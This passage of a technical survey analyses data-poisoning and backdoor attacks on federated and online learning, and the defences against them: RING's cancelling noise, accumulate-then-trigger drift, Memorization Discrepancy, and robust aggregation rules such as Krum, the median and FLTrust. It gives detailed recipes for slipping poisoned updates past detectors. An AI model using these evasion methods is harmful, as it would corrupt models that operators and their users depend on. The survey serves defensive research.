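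The researchers then designed an attack called RING, which avoids this trade-off. Each malicious client draws random noise, subtracts the average of the group's draws, and adds the result to its update. If four clients draw 3, −1, 4 and 2 for some weight, the average is 2, and they add 1, −3, 2 and 0. Each update looks noisy by itself, but the added noise sums to zero, so it cancels out when the server combines the updates. Against RING, FLAME kept 92% of the malicious updates and only 44% of the honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded 99.99% of the time.

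Across four datasets and six defences, RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none. When there are only two malicious clients, however, their noise vectors are exact opposites, and two of the detectors could often exploit that pattern. RING also depends on honest clients adding enough noise to conceal the malicious updates. When Li and colleagues reduced the clipping bound on MNIST from 10 to 1, which also reduces the noise, three of the six defences cut RING's success rate to below 20%, but accuracy under those three fell from about 91% to between 59% and 67%.

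Adding noise at the server, after the malicious clients' noise had cancelled out, worked no better. The strongest setting reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also made the model almost useless, reducing its accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%.

Nobody appears to have combined RING with an accumulative phase, though it should be possible in principle, because RING changes only the noise and can carry any malicious gradient. An accumulative attacker might not need RING, however. Suppose the attacker pushes the model by 0.01 per round in one direction, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.1. The push is almost impossible to detect in a single round. After 1,000 rounds, the pushes add up to 10, while the noise partly cancels and typically adds up to about 3.

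## Comparing the current model with an earlier one

Changes too small to detect in one training step can add up over many, so comparing the model with an earlier copy may reveal an attack that examining the current model alone would miss. Zhu and colleagues (ICML 2023) used this idea to design a defence against the accumulate-then-trigger attack in online learning. Their Memorization Discrepancy score measures how differently the current model and a saved earlier one respond to the same sample. Their Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction procedure uses this score to decide which samples to alter before training on them.

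### How the score works

A classifier gives every class a probability. Write p for the earlier model's probability for a class and q for the current model's. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

score = Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are two classes and the earlier model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.02. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.51.

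The current and earlier models disagree somewhat even on clean samples, because the model has learned something since the earlier copy was saved. They should disagree more on poisoned samples, because the attacker picks the pixel changes that work best on the current weights, and those changes tend to affect the earlier model's output less.

The two models must be far enough apart for this to work. A copy saved one step ago would respond almost exactly as the current model does. Zhu and colleagues measured mean scores for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at different distances:

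| Epochs between the two models | Clean images | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 |

Using an even earlier model for the comparison helps up to a point. At 36 epochs the earlier model had hardly begun to learn, so its predictions differed from the current model's on clean images too.

Clean data can also score high if they are new. Zhu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 model on photographs of house numbers and found that the scores of these photographs depended less on the age of the earlier copy than the scores of poisoned images did. But house numbers are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. A harder case would be a product that a shop started selling last week, if the current model had been trained on it and the earlier one had not. The two models' outputs would then differ even though nobody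 had poisoned the data.

### A theorem that depends on its assumption

Zhu and colleagues support the score with a theorem. It states that, during some period of training, the gap between the discrepancies of poisoned and clean samples is proportional to

L(clean data; earlier model) − L(clean data; current model)

The more the model has improved since the earlier copy, the easier it should be to tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

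The proof assumes that poisoning a sample changes a model's output in proportion to how much further the attacker could raise that model's loss. If the highest loss the attacker could cause is 5, the current model's loss is 0.5 and the earlier model's is 1.5, the attacker can raise the current model's loss by another 4.5 and the earlier model's by 3.5. The difference is 1, which is also the difference between the two models' losses. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumed proportionality, which is supported only by an intuitive argument and a plot. In the plot, it held roughly when the earlier copy came from epoch 5 or later, but not when it came from an earlier epoch.

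The theorem also describes a slightly different quantity from the score. It compares one poisoned sample made for the current model with another made for the earlier model, whereas the score uses the same sample on both. The theorem is better treated as a reason to try the score than as a guarantee that it works.

If the relationship holds, it suggests a weakness. The gap would be small once the model stopped improving, and an attacker who gradually raised the loss on clean data would shrink the gap further.

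### Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning

The correction step adapts adversarial training, which was invented to protect finished models from altered inputs. For each training image, the operator searches for the version with the highest loss, keeping pixel changes within a small limit, and trains the model on that version.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed why this also helps against poisoning that slightly alters correctly labelled images. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the poisoned version. The loss on the original therefore can't exceed the highest loss within that distance:

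average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, which limits the left-hand side. If the operator searches within a smaller distance than the attacker used, the original may lie outside the search range, in which case the limit no longer holds. If the operator searches much further, the limit holds but may be too loose to be useful.

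In an example based on their analysis, two classes differ in one strong feature, which averages 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and in 10,000 weak features, which average 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all the features and gets about 92% of clean samples right. An attacker can swap the two class averages of each weak feature by shifting its values by 0.02. A model trained on the altered data then associates the weak features with the wrong classes, so on clean data they cancel out the strong feature and accuracy falls to 50%. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 produces a model that ignores the weak features, since a shift of that size could reverse any of them, and its accuracy is about 84%.

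The model would also have scored 84% instead of 92% if nobody had attacked it. Experiments show this loss of accuracy too. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data fell from 94.45% with ordinary training to 89.77% with a limit of 4/255 and 85.10% with 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

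Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, extended the method to backdoors and attacks on chosen inputs by creating poisoned samples during training and adding them to the batches. Other researchers looked for poisons that survive adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) was an early attempt. More recent ones concern "unlearnable examples", data altered so that models trained on them perform badly. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that two earlier types fail once the operator's limit reaches half the attacker's, and presents a new type claimed to work at both small and large limits. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training reached only 74.5% accuracy on altered data, 21.5 points below training on the originals.

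These results don't contradict the inequality, which is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss small. If a poison keeps that loss high, the inequality still holds but is uninformative.

Tao and colleagues assume a fixed dataset in shuffled order and leave attacks that exploit the order of the data to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover the accumulate-then-trigger attack. Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training against this attack and found that altering every sample lowers accuracy considerably when the stream is clean.

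### Correcting only the suspicious samples

Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction tries to avoid that loss by leaving most clean samples alone. For every sample in a new batch, it works as follows:

1. Run the sample through the current model and a fixed earlier copy, and compute the score.
2. If the score is no higher than a threshold P, leave the sample unchanged.
3. Otherwise, shift each pixel by a small amount in the direction that lowers the current model's loss on the sample's label, staying within a set distance of the original image.
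4. Compute the score again, and repeat step 3 until the score is no higher than P or the number of steps reaches its limit.

The current model then trains on the resulting batch. For CIFAR-10, the earlier copy came from epoch 20 of the 40-epoch burn-in phase, and the threshold for batch m was

P = 0.5 + 0.02m

The threshold rises because the current model keeps moving away from the fixed copy, which raises the scores of clean samples as well. At batch 10, P is 0.70, so the procedure corrects a sample that scores 1.58 (the average for poisoned images in the table above at 20 epochs) and leaves alone one that scores 0.47 (the average for clean images).

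This correction changes samples to lower their loss, with the aim of undoing the attacker's harmful change. Adversarial training changes samples to raise their loss, so the guarantee of Tao and colleagues doesn't carry over. Samples with a lower loss also tend to produce smaller gradients, so the correction may work partly by limiting gradient size, as clipping does. The published tests don't separate the two effects.

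The correction relies on correct labels, so it suits this attack, which leaves labels unchanged. But it would alter a mislabelled image to fit the wrong label.

### Results on three datasets

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on batches of 100 images. The third column below gives accuracy after 100 clean batches, and the next two give accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and accuracy at the start | Defence | Clean stream | Before trigger | After trigger | Seconds per batch |
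|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 86.3% | None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% | 0.021 |
| | Clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 0.025 |
| | Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 0.374 |
| | Sample correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% | 0.324 |
| SVHN, 94.6% | None | 93.4% | 85.4% | 70.4% | 0.020 |
| | Clipping | 94.5% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 0.025 |
| | Adversarial training | 89.9% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 0.363 |
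| | Sample correction | 94.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 0.069 |
| CIFAR-100, 59.0% | None | 55.8% | 42.9% | 32.6% | 0.019 |
| | Clipping | 60.2% | 49.8% | 43.8% | 0.031 |
| | Adversarial training | 49.5% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 0.373 |
| | Sample correction | 55.0% | 48.6% | 45.4% | 0.295 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes.

Each of the three defences is much better than none, and the differences between them are small. Sample correction ended 2.2 points above clipping on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on SVHN and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, where its own results typically varied by 1.4 points between runs.

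Sample correction's clearest advantage is over adversarial training on clean data, where it was about 5 to 7.5 points more accurate. Clipping did better still on two of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, sample correction was 1.6 points more accurate than clipping during an attack, but 5.2 points less accurate on a clean stream. Clipping may look better here than it would in a live service. It slows learning, so the model keeps most of its burn-in accuracy over 100 batches, but the model would also adapt slowly to changes in the data. Clipping's protection also depends heavily on the bound, as Pang and colleagues found, and the comparison gives only one clipping result per dataset.

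Sample correction took about 16 times as long per batch as undefended training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3.5 times as long on SVHN. Clipping took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long. Operators also have to store an earlier copy of the model, but many already save checkpoints for recovery.

Several variants of adversarial training did worse than the basic method on CIFAR-10, ending between 68.4% and 72.5%. Friendly adversarial training, a variant that looks for milder alterations, did slightly better at 76.2%. This variant doesn't use a comparison with an earlier model, so part of sample correction's remaining advantage may come from altering images less rather than from choosing the right ones.

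### Most of the remaining damage comes before the trigger

With sample correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.0 points, 5.1 of them before the trigger batch arrived. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on SVHN and 13.6 on CIFAR-100, with 4.7 and 10.4 of those points, respectively, lost before the trigger. The defence is better at reducing the single-step drop than at protecting the model during the accumulative phase.

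That phase was also short. The simulation released the trigger batch as soon as the training loss passed a set limit. On CIFAR-10, this happened after one poisoned batch without a defence and after three with any of the defences. The longest run on the three datasets took nine batches. In the best-known run of Pang and colleagues, the attacker took 1,000 steps and accuracy fell by just over a point.

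In a separate CIFAR-10 test with the same threshold, Zhu and colleagues recorded accuracies of 86.3%, 85.9%, 84.2%, 81.2% and 77.1% after successive batches. Accuracy fell by more each time, but it never collapsed suddenly. A check that tested each update on a copy of the model, and rejected any that lowered accuracy by more than 1 point, would have stopped the second poisoned batch. The experiments therefore show that sample correction helps against a fast attack that a simple check could also have caught, but its effect against a slow attack is unknown.

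The threshold may be a problem in a slow attack. At batch 1,000 the formula gives P = 20.5, while the highest average score for poisoned images in the ResNet measurements was 4.10. Unless scores grew as quickly as the threshold, the procedure would have stopped correcting anything long before then. The operator could lower the threshold by switching to a newer copy, but if the attack had already begun, the new copy might be partly poisoned too.

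### Setting the threshold

A threshold that is too high lets the attack through. When Zhu and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.5 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 77.1% to 66.5%. Lowering it to 0.1 gave no extra protection and reduced accuracy by about 1.4 points after eight clean batches. The safe range extends fairly far below 0.5, at least for this attack.

The chosen threshold doesn't reliably separate clean samples from poisoned ones. At batch 10, when P is 0.70, clean CIFAR-10 images scored 0.81 on average. Over 50 clean batches, the condition for correction was met 28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. This false positive rate would be far too high for a filter that discards flagged samples, but it does little harm here because the samples stay in the batch with slightly altered pixels. On SVHN, clean images scored 0.22 or less over the first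 11 batches, well below the threshold, which probably explains why the method ran much faster there.

Poisoned samples also get past the threshold:

| Threshold | Model accuracy | Share of attack samples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Medium | 83.7% | 37.5% |
| Low | 80.8% | 12.5% |

Zhu and colleagues don't give the numerical thresholds for this test. All three shares are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight batches, which would make the precise values unreliable.

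The right threshold also depends on which earlier copy is used. When the copy came from epoch 30 instead of epoch 20 and the threshold stayed the same, accuracy after the trigger was only 63.6%. A newer copy is more similar to the current model, so poisoned samples score lower and more of them pass. Adjusting the threshold brought accuracy back to 76.8%. Zhu and colleagues list the work of setting the threshold as one of the method's limitations.

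Poisoned images can score lower than clean ones, the opposite of what the method relies on. With VGG-11, another common image classifier, they did so on average at five of the six distances up to 24 epochs. At 20 epochs, the distance used for the main CIFAR-10 results, the averages were 0.89 for poisoned images and 0.95 for clean ones, a difference that no threshold could use well. The scores separated only from 28 epochs, where the averages were 3.65 for poisoned images and 1.98 for clean ones. Zhu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for VGG-11, so an operator using a different network would have to measure the scores before relying on the method.

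### An attacker who knows about the score

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to keep the two models in agreement. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a third term to the attacker's target gradient in the accumulative phase. This term, weighted by β, moves the current model's predictions on the poisoned samples back towards those of the earlier copy.

| β | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger |
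|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% |

The single-step drop shrinks from 30 points to about 5, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that evading the score weakens the attack. This is encouraging, but the table is for standard training, so it shows how much evasion weakens the attack on an undefended model. It doesn't show whether the attack gets past sample correction.

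The paper doesn't give the scores of these adapted samples, so we can't tell whether the defence would catch them. If samples made with β = 0.05 scored below the threshold, the procedure would leave them unchanged and the defended model's accuracy would end near 59.9%. Even at β = 0.2, an undetected attack would leave accuracy at about 74.9%, lower than the 77.3% that sample correction achieved against an attacker who didn't account for it. A proper test would run the same attack against the defended model and let the attacker choose the best β.

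In the tests that did use the defended model, the attackers did not try to evade the score. Final accuracy was between 77.3% and 79.3% across three ways of generating the altered images, and between 78.2% and 79.7% when the attacker worked from older copies of the model. The second result is useful because real attackers may not see the current weights. But without matching results for an undefended model, it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy is due to the defence and how much to a weaker attack.

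### A small federated trial

A federated server can't correct samples it never sees, so Zhu and colleagues tested using the score to guide clipping in a simulated attack on CIFAR-10. After 500 steps of the accumulative phase, accuracy was 69.23% without a defence, 78.95% with ordinary clipping and 79.84% with score-guided clipping. On clean updates, both kinds of clipping ended at 85.43%.

The gain is less than a point, and the results stop before any trigger batch, so they don't measure the single-step drop. The description is also too brief to show how a server without training samples would obtain the scores. Zhu and colleagues call the trial preliminary.

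### Related work since 2024

A limited search for work from 2024 to 2026 found no direct successor to Memorization Discrepancy and no independent test of it. Some later methods also compare versions of a model from different times, but they address other attacks.

The closest study is *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that learn a series of tasks without keeping old data. The attacker controls the data for one task, can't see the model, and applies ordinary image corruptions such as blurring. In one CIFAR-100 test, this lowered final accuracy over all tasks from 48.8% to 39.1%. Monitoring accuracy on the new task didn't reveal the problem, because the operator's validation images came from the same corrupted source.

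Their defence saves the model before each task and compares the model's internal values on the new data before and after training. It adds up the changes layer by layer, and if the total grows faster than it did for a task known to be clean, the operator restores the saved model and skips the task. The defence detected 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes.

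Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% in the two cases. But 92% of the tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about the same or better. The figures imply false alarms on roughly 7% and 12% of clean tasks, so only about half of the alarms were real in the first case and a third in the second. With each false alarm, the operator loses a whole task of honest data. The comparison also happens after training on the task has finished, so in an accumulate-then-trigger attack it might lead to a rollback but couldn't stop the trigger step.

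*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) presents BaDLoss, which records each training example's loss over several epochs and removes examples whose losses develop differently from those of known clean ones. BaDLoss targets backdoors in fixed datasets. A sample in a stream may pass through training only once, in which case it has no loss history to compare.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also finds that poisoning often doesn't show up in accuracy. In one test with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, its defence learned faster than two standard continual learning methods that had no protection against poisoning.

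*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guarantees for online learning against attackers who watch the model and adapt. Pang and colleagues' online experiments use a similar attacker. However, the guarantees assume that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, whereas an accumulate-then-trigger attacker may alter every image in a batch and choose when to do it.

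## Aggregation rules that judge one round at a time

A federated server has no training samples to correct, but it can protect the model by combining client updates with a rule more robust than averaging. The best-known alternatives are memoryless rules, which use only the current round's updates.

### How one client moves the mean

Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, which average 1.05. If a fifth client sends −5, the mean drops to −0.16 and the model moves the wrong way. With the recovered-offset trick, the fifth client can set the mean to any value. For example, sending −54.2 makes the mean −10.

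Weighting the clients differently doesn't help, because an attacker can cancel their weight by dividing their update by it. The GuardFed paper by Li and colleagues cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine client. A robust rule therefore has to use the values themselves to decide which ones to ignore or shrink.

### Median and trimmed mean

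The coordinate-wise median treats every weight of the model separately and takes the middle of the values that the clients sent for it. The trimmed mean sorts those values, drops a share β at each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n)

In the example, the median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end (β = 0.2) removes −5 and 1.2 and leaves an average of 1.0. The result would be the same if the attacker had sent −5,000.

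The attacker could also send 0.9, which doesn't stand out because an honest client sent the same value. The median and the trimmed mean are both still 1.0, which is 0.05 below the honest mean. The plain mean would be closer, at 1.02. The median and the trimmed mean limit how far one client can move the result, but the attacker can reach that limit with an ordinary value.

Both rules can tolerate malicious clients if they make up less than half of the total. The trimmed mean also needs β to be at least the malicious share. With 100 clients and β = 0.2, the server drops the 20 lowest values for each weight, so if 30 clients send −5, ten of those values stay in the average.

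### Krum

Krum looks at whole updates and picks the one with the closest neighbours. If the server expects at most f malicious clients, it gives update uᵢ the score

score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round.

With five clients and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. The update of −5 scores 70.81, while 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.02. If the attacker instead sends 0.9, it matches an honest client's update exactly. Both updates then score 0.01, the lowest score, so Krum returns 0.9. This is 0.15 below the honest mean, three times the error of the median.

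A malicious client whose update Krum selects controls the whole step. In a test in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious client's update in 34 of 40 rounds, and validation accuracy became extremely low. The attacker wanted a targeted error in a model that otherwise worked, so in that sense the attack did too much damage. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages the m updates with the lowest scores, depends less on any one client.

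*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) compared several rules on MNIST with 20 clients. The model learned more slowly with Krum than with most other rules, even when nobody attacked. When 6 of the 20 clients sent large random noise, plain averaging failed, but with the median the model learned only slightly more slowly than it did with averaging and no attack.

They also studied faults that corrupt different entries of different updates. Suppose five clients each send an update with five entries, and each update has one bad entry, in a different position. No update is fully correct, so Krum can't return a good one. The median still works, because only one of the five values in each position is bad.

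### Spectral filtering, clustering and a trusted gradient

DnC, short for "divide and conquer", is designed to remove a group of updates that departs from the rest in a common direction. It uses a random subset of the weights to save computation. It subtracts the average update, finds the direction along which the updates vary most, and removes those farthest out along that direction. The number removed is a multiple of the assumed number of malicious clients, so DnC discards honest updates even when there is no attack.

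This can reveal shifts that are too small to detect in any single weight. Suppose 80 honest clients send updates with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 weights, and 20 malicious clients shift every weight by 0.3. Along the direction of the shift, the malicious updates are displaced by 0.3 × √10,000 = 30, while the honest ones still vary by about 1. With a sample of 1,000 weights, the displacement is still 9.5.

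FLAME groups updates by the angles between them and keeps the main group, clips the updates in that group to the median norm, and adds random noise to the combined model. Grouping by angle ignores length, so it treats the updates (1, 0) and (50, 0) as identical. The clipping step then limits the length of the larger one.

FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. The server computes its own update g₀ on these data and gives each client update a trust score:

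trust score = max(0, cosine of the angle between uᵢ and g₀)

The server then rescales every client update to the norm of g₀ and takes an average weighted by the scores. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0). An honest update of (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. A malicious update of (−4, 3) has a cosine of −0.8 with g₀, so its score is 0. A malicious update of (6, −8) scores 0.6, but the server shortens it to (0.6, −0.8) before averaging. The weighted average of this update and the honest one is (0.71, 0), which is shorter than the honest update but points in the same direction as g₀.

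Under this formula, the combined update is never longer than g₀, and its inner product with g₀ is never negative. These limits hold however many clients are malicious, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the root dataset.

The benchmark paper *SoK* lists how many malicious clients each rule can tolerate in theory and how the rule's computing time grows. In the table, n is the number of clients, f the number of malicious clients and d the number of model weights.

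| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | dn |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half | dn log n |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | dn² |
| DnC | Fewer than half | Cube of the number of sampled weights |
| FLAME | Fewer than half | dn² |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit, relies on root dataset | dn |

Increasing the number of clients from 100 to 1,000 requires about 10 times as much computation for the median and about 100 times as much for Krum or FLAME, because they compare every pair of updates.

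### What the guarantees assume

The tolerated shares can give a false sense of safety, because the proofs behind them also restrict how much honest updates may differ. Xie and colleagues give these conditions for Krum and the median. Let g be the true gradient and D the typical distance of an honest update from it. If

η × D < ‖g‖

then on average the combined update has a positive inner product with g, so a small enough step lowers the loss. The factor η depends on the rule and on the number of clients. With 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, it is about 3.7 for the median and 14.4 for Krum. For Krum, honest updates would therefore have to lie within about a fourteenth of the gradient's length from the true gradient.

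This condition is demanding, and it probably becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum while the gradients of individual examples continue to differ. An accumulate-then-trigger attack begins after a burn-in phase, when the model is already fairly accurate. A rule may still work when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

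### Attacks that stay within honest variation

A Little Is Enough, an attack from 2019, takes advantage of the disagreement among honest clients. For each weight, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and every malicious client sends μ − zσ. *SoK* gives the rule for choosing z. It is the largest value for which

Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

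With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the right-hand side is 49/80 and z is about 0.29. About 31 of the 80 honest clients then send values lower than the malicious ones. Together with the 20 malicious clients, they form a majority of 51, which pulls the median down to about the malicious value. A more extreme value would hardly move the median further and would be easier to spot. With 40 malicious clients, z rises to about 0.9.

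The same attack can defeat Krum. In the example with 10,000 weights, a typical honest update lies at a distance of about 100 from the honest average, because its small deviations add up over all the weights. A malicious update that shifts each weight by 0.3 lies only 30 away, and the malicious updates are identical to each other, so Krum ranks them as the most typical. DnC has a better chance of catching them because it looks for this kind of shared shift.

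Inner-product manipulation exploits a different weakness. According to *SoK*, most robust rules guarantee only that the result lies within some distance of the honest mean, which doesn't rule out a step in the opposite direction. Suppose the honest mean has norm 1, individual honest updates lie about 10 from it, and the malicious clients all send the honest mean multiplied by −0.5. Their updates are only 1.5 from the mean, much closer than the honest ones, but a step based on them raises the loss.

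Min-Max moves the malicious update from the honest mean as far as possible in a harmful direction, while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. For the honest values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, that limit is 0.3, so an attacker pushing downwards can go as low as 0.9, the value used earlier.

When the model has many weights, an attacker can move an update much farther from the average without it standing out. If honest updates are each a distance of 100 from their average, in unrelated directions, they are about 141 from one another. A malicious update can also be 100 from the average and no farther from any honest update than honest updates are from one another. Averaging mostly cancels the honest deviations but not the malicious ones, which all point the same way.

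### Clients with different data

Honest updates differ more when clients hold different kinds of data, for example when one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients. An attacker can then shift the aggregate further. Suppose the four honest clients send 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, which also average 1.05, and the attacker sends 0.2. The median drops to 0.8 and the trimmed mean to 0.73. The errors are 0.25 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 when the honest clients nearly agreed.

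According to Li and colleagues, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean become much weaker in such settings because natural differences hide small manipulations.

Differences between clients' data also cause harm without any attacker. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call honest clients with unusual updates "benign outliers" and argue that existing defences often remove them and so make the final model worse on the kinds of data those clients hold. They expect FLTrust to have this problem too, because a small root dataset can't represent every kind of client.

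Bucketing is one way to reduce the spread. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. But one malicious client can spoil a whole group, so the server can tolerate fewer malicious clients. With 100 clients in groups of two, the limit for Krum drops from 48 to 23.

An attacker can also do harm without sending unusual updates. In the Mimic attack, malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. A rule that judges updates by their values cannot distinguish the copies from the original.

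In tests on the shopping dataset Purchase, *XFED* found that attacks lowered accuracy by less as clients' data became more different, even though such differences give the attacker more room. One reason is that the model was already less accurate without an attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Accuracy losses in recent tests

*XFED* (2026) also tested most of these rules against older attacks and a new one that requires no communication between malicious clients. Each malicious client computes an honest update, then shifts it in the opposite direction. To set the distance, the client takes each weight's past round-to-round changes in the global model and adds their median to four times the median deviation from that median. For example, if a weight's past changes were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, the median is 2 and the median deviation is 1, which gives 6. The distance is the norm of the results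 for all the weights.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. The losses are in percentage points, measured over the last tenth of training.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss, Min-Max | Loss, A Little Is Enough | Loss, XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 86.54% | 22.09 | 38.92 | 76.54 |
| Median | 82.38% | 20.46 | 18.78 | 26.12 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.40% | 16.02 | 38.55 | 51.22 |
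| Multi-Krum | 81.56% | 20.62 | 22.44 | 21.93 |
| FLAME | 84.25% | 28.44 | 62.15 | 67.53 |
| FLTrust | 80.20% | 7.66 | 8.67 | 8.77 |

Only FLTrust kept every loss in the table under 10 points. The median and Multi-Krum prevented a complete collapse but still lost about 20 points or more in most cases. An older attack designed for a known rule did even more damage, reducing the median by 34.56 points and the trimmed mean by 52.40.

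FLAME did worse than the plain mean against the two older attacks. A filter can do this by removing honest updates while keeping malicious ones. For example, if it keeps all 10 malicious updates but removes 20 of the 40 honest ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 33%. FLAME rejected many honest clients in earlier tests, so this may explain the result, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

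All the robust rules also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, by between about 2 points (FLAME) and 6 points (FLTrust and the trimmed mean).

FLTrust depends heavily on its root dataset. In XFED's experiments, accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.91% to 61.9% when the classes in that dataset were less balanced. XFED recommends FLTrust when the server can collect suitable data, and Multi-Krum when it can't and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. But the paper objects that holding client data on the server goes against the purpose of federated learning. On MNIST, XFED's attack broke FLAME with 5% of clients malicious.

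These results come from the developers of a new attack, who had reason to choose settings that favour it. The results also don't include DnC. In 2023, Yan and colleagues had already described both DnC and FLTrust as vulnerable to newer attacks.

*SoK* (2025) covers far more combinations, with 15 attacks, 17 defences (including DnC) and 2,040 settings. Across the defences, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation were among the most effective attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, crude attacks such as random noise and reversed signs did more damage. A careful disguise is therefore not always the attacker's best choice, at least when some of the defences are weak. Raj and colleagues warn that defences are hard to compare across papers because studies use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures of success.

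### What the rules might do against an accumulate-then-trigger attack

Pang and colleagues used a plain sum in their federated experiments and clipped the total in some runs. They tried none of the robust rules, so the fall to 27.66% doesn't show that these rules fail. A limited search found no direct test by anyone else, so the analysis below is inferred from how the rules work.

The rules should do well against a single client that tries to reverse a round. Suppose 100 honest updates add up to (0.8, 0.6) and the attacker wants a total of (−0.8, −0.6). One malicious client would have to send roughly (−1.6, −1.2), which has norm 2, while the honest updates contribute only about 0.01 each. The median and the trimmed mean would barely move, and Krum would choose another update. DnC should find the malicious update far out along the main direction. FLAME would at least shorten it to the median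 norm, and FLTrust would give it a score of zero, provided the server's own gradient agrees with the honest total.

During the accumulative phase, the attacker wants a much smaller change. In the earlier example, the honest total was (1, 0) and the attacker aimed for (1, 0.4). One client can add the whole 0.4, or many clients can share it. The table below compares these two options for 100 clients, looking only at the second weight. It assumes the honest values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05.

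| Rule | Shift if one client sends 0.4 | Shift if 20 clients send 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | 0.0007 | 0.0067 |
| Median | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

The median lets through about a sixth of the shift the attacker wants when the attacker controls one client, but four times as much as the plain mean does when 20 clients coordinate. The values near the middle decide the median, so 20 identical values there move it more than they would move the mean. Krum could let through even more, as it may choose one of the matching updates and return the full 0.02.

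One client in 100 was enough against the plain sum, but a robust rule might force the attacker to control many more clients or prepare for more rounds. How much the rule would help depends on how large the drift is compared with the differences between honest updates, and the paper doesn't report this. The attacker can also spread the drift over millions of weights, so that even a single client's change to each weight is small enough to hide.

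FLTrust should slow the drift without stopping it. Suppose the server's gradient and all 80 honest updates are (1, 0), and each of the 20 malicious clients sends (1, 2) to bring the plain average to (1, 0.4). FLTrust gives each malicious update a trust score of 0.45. After it rescales and weights the updates, the combined update drifts by 0.09 instead of 0.4, so the attacker would need about four times as many rounds to cause the same drift. In practice, honest updates would also score below 1, which would give the malicious ones more relative weight.

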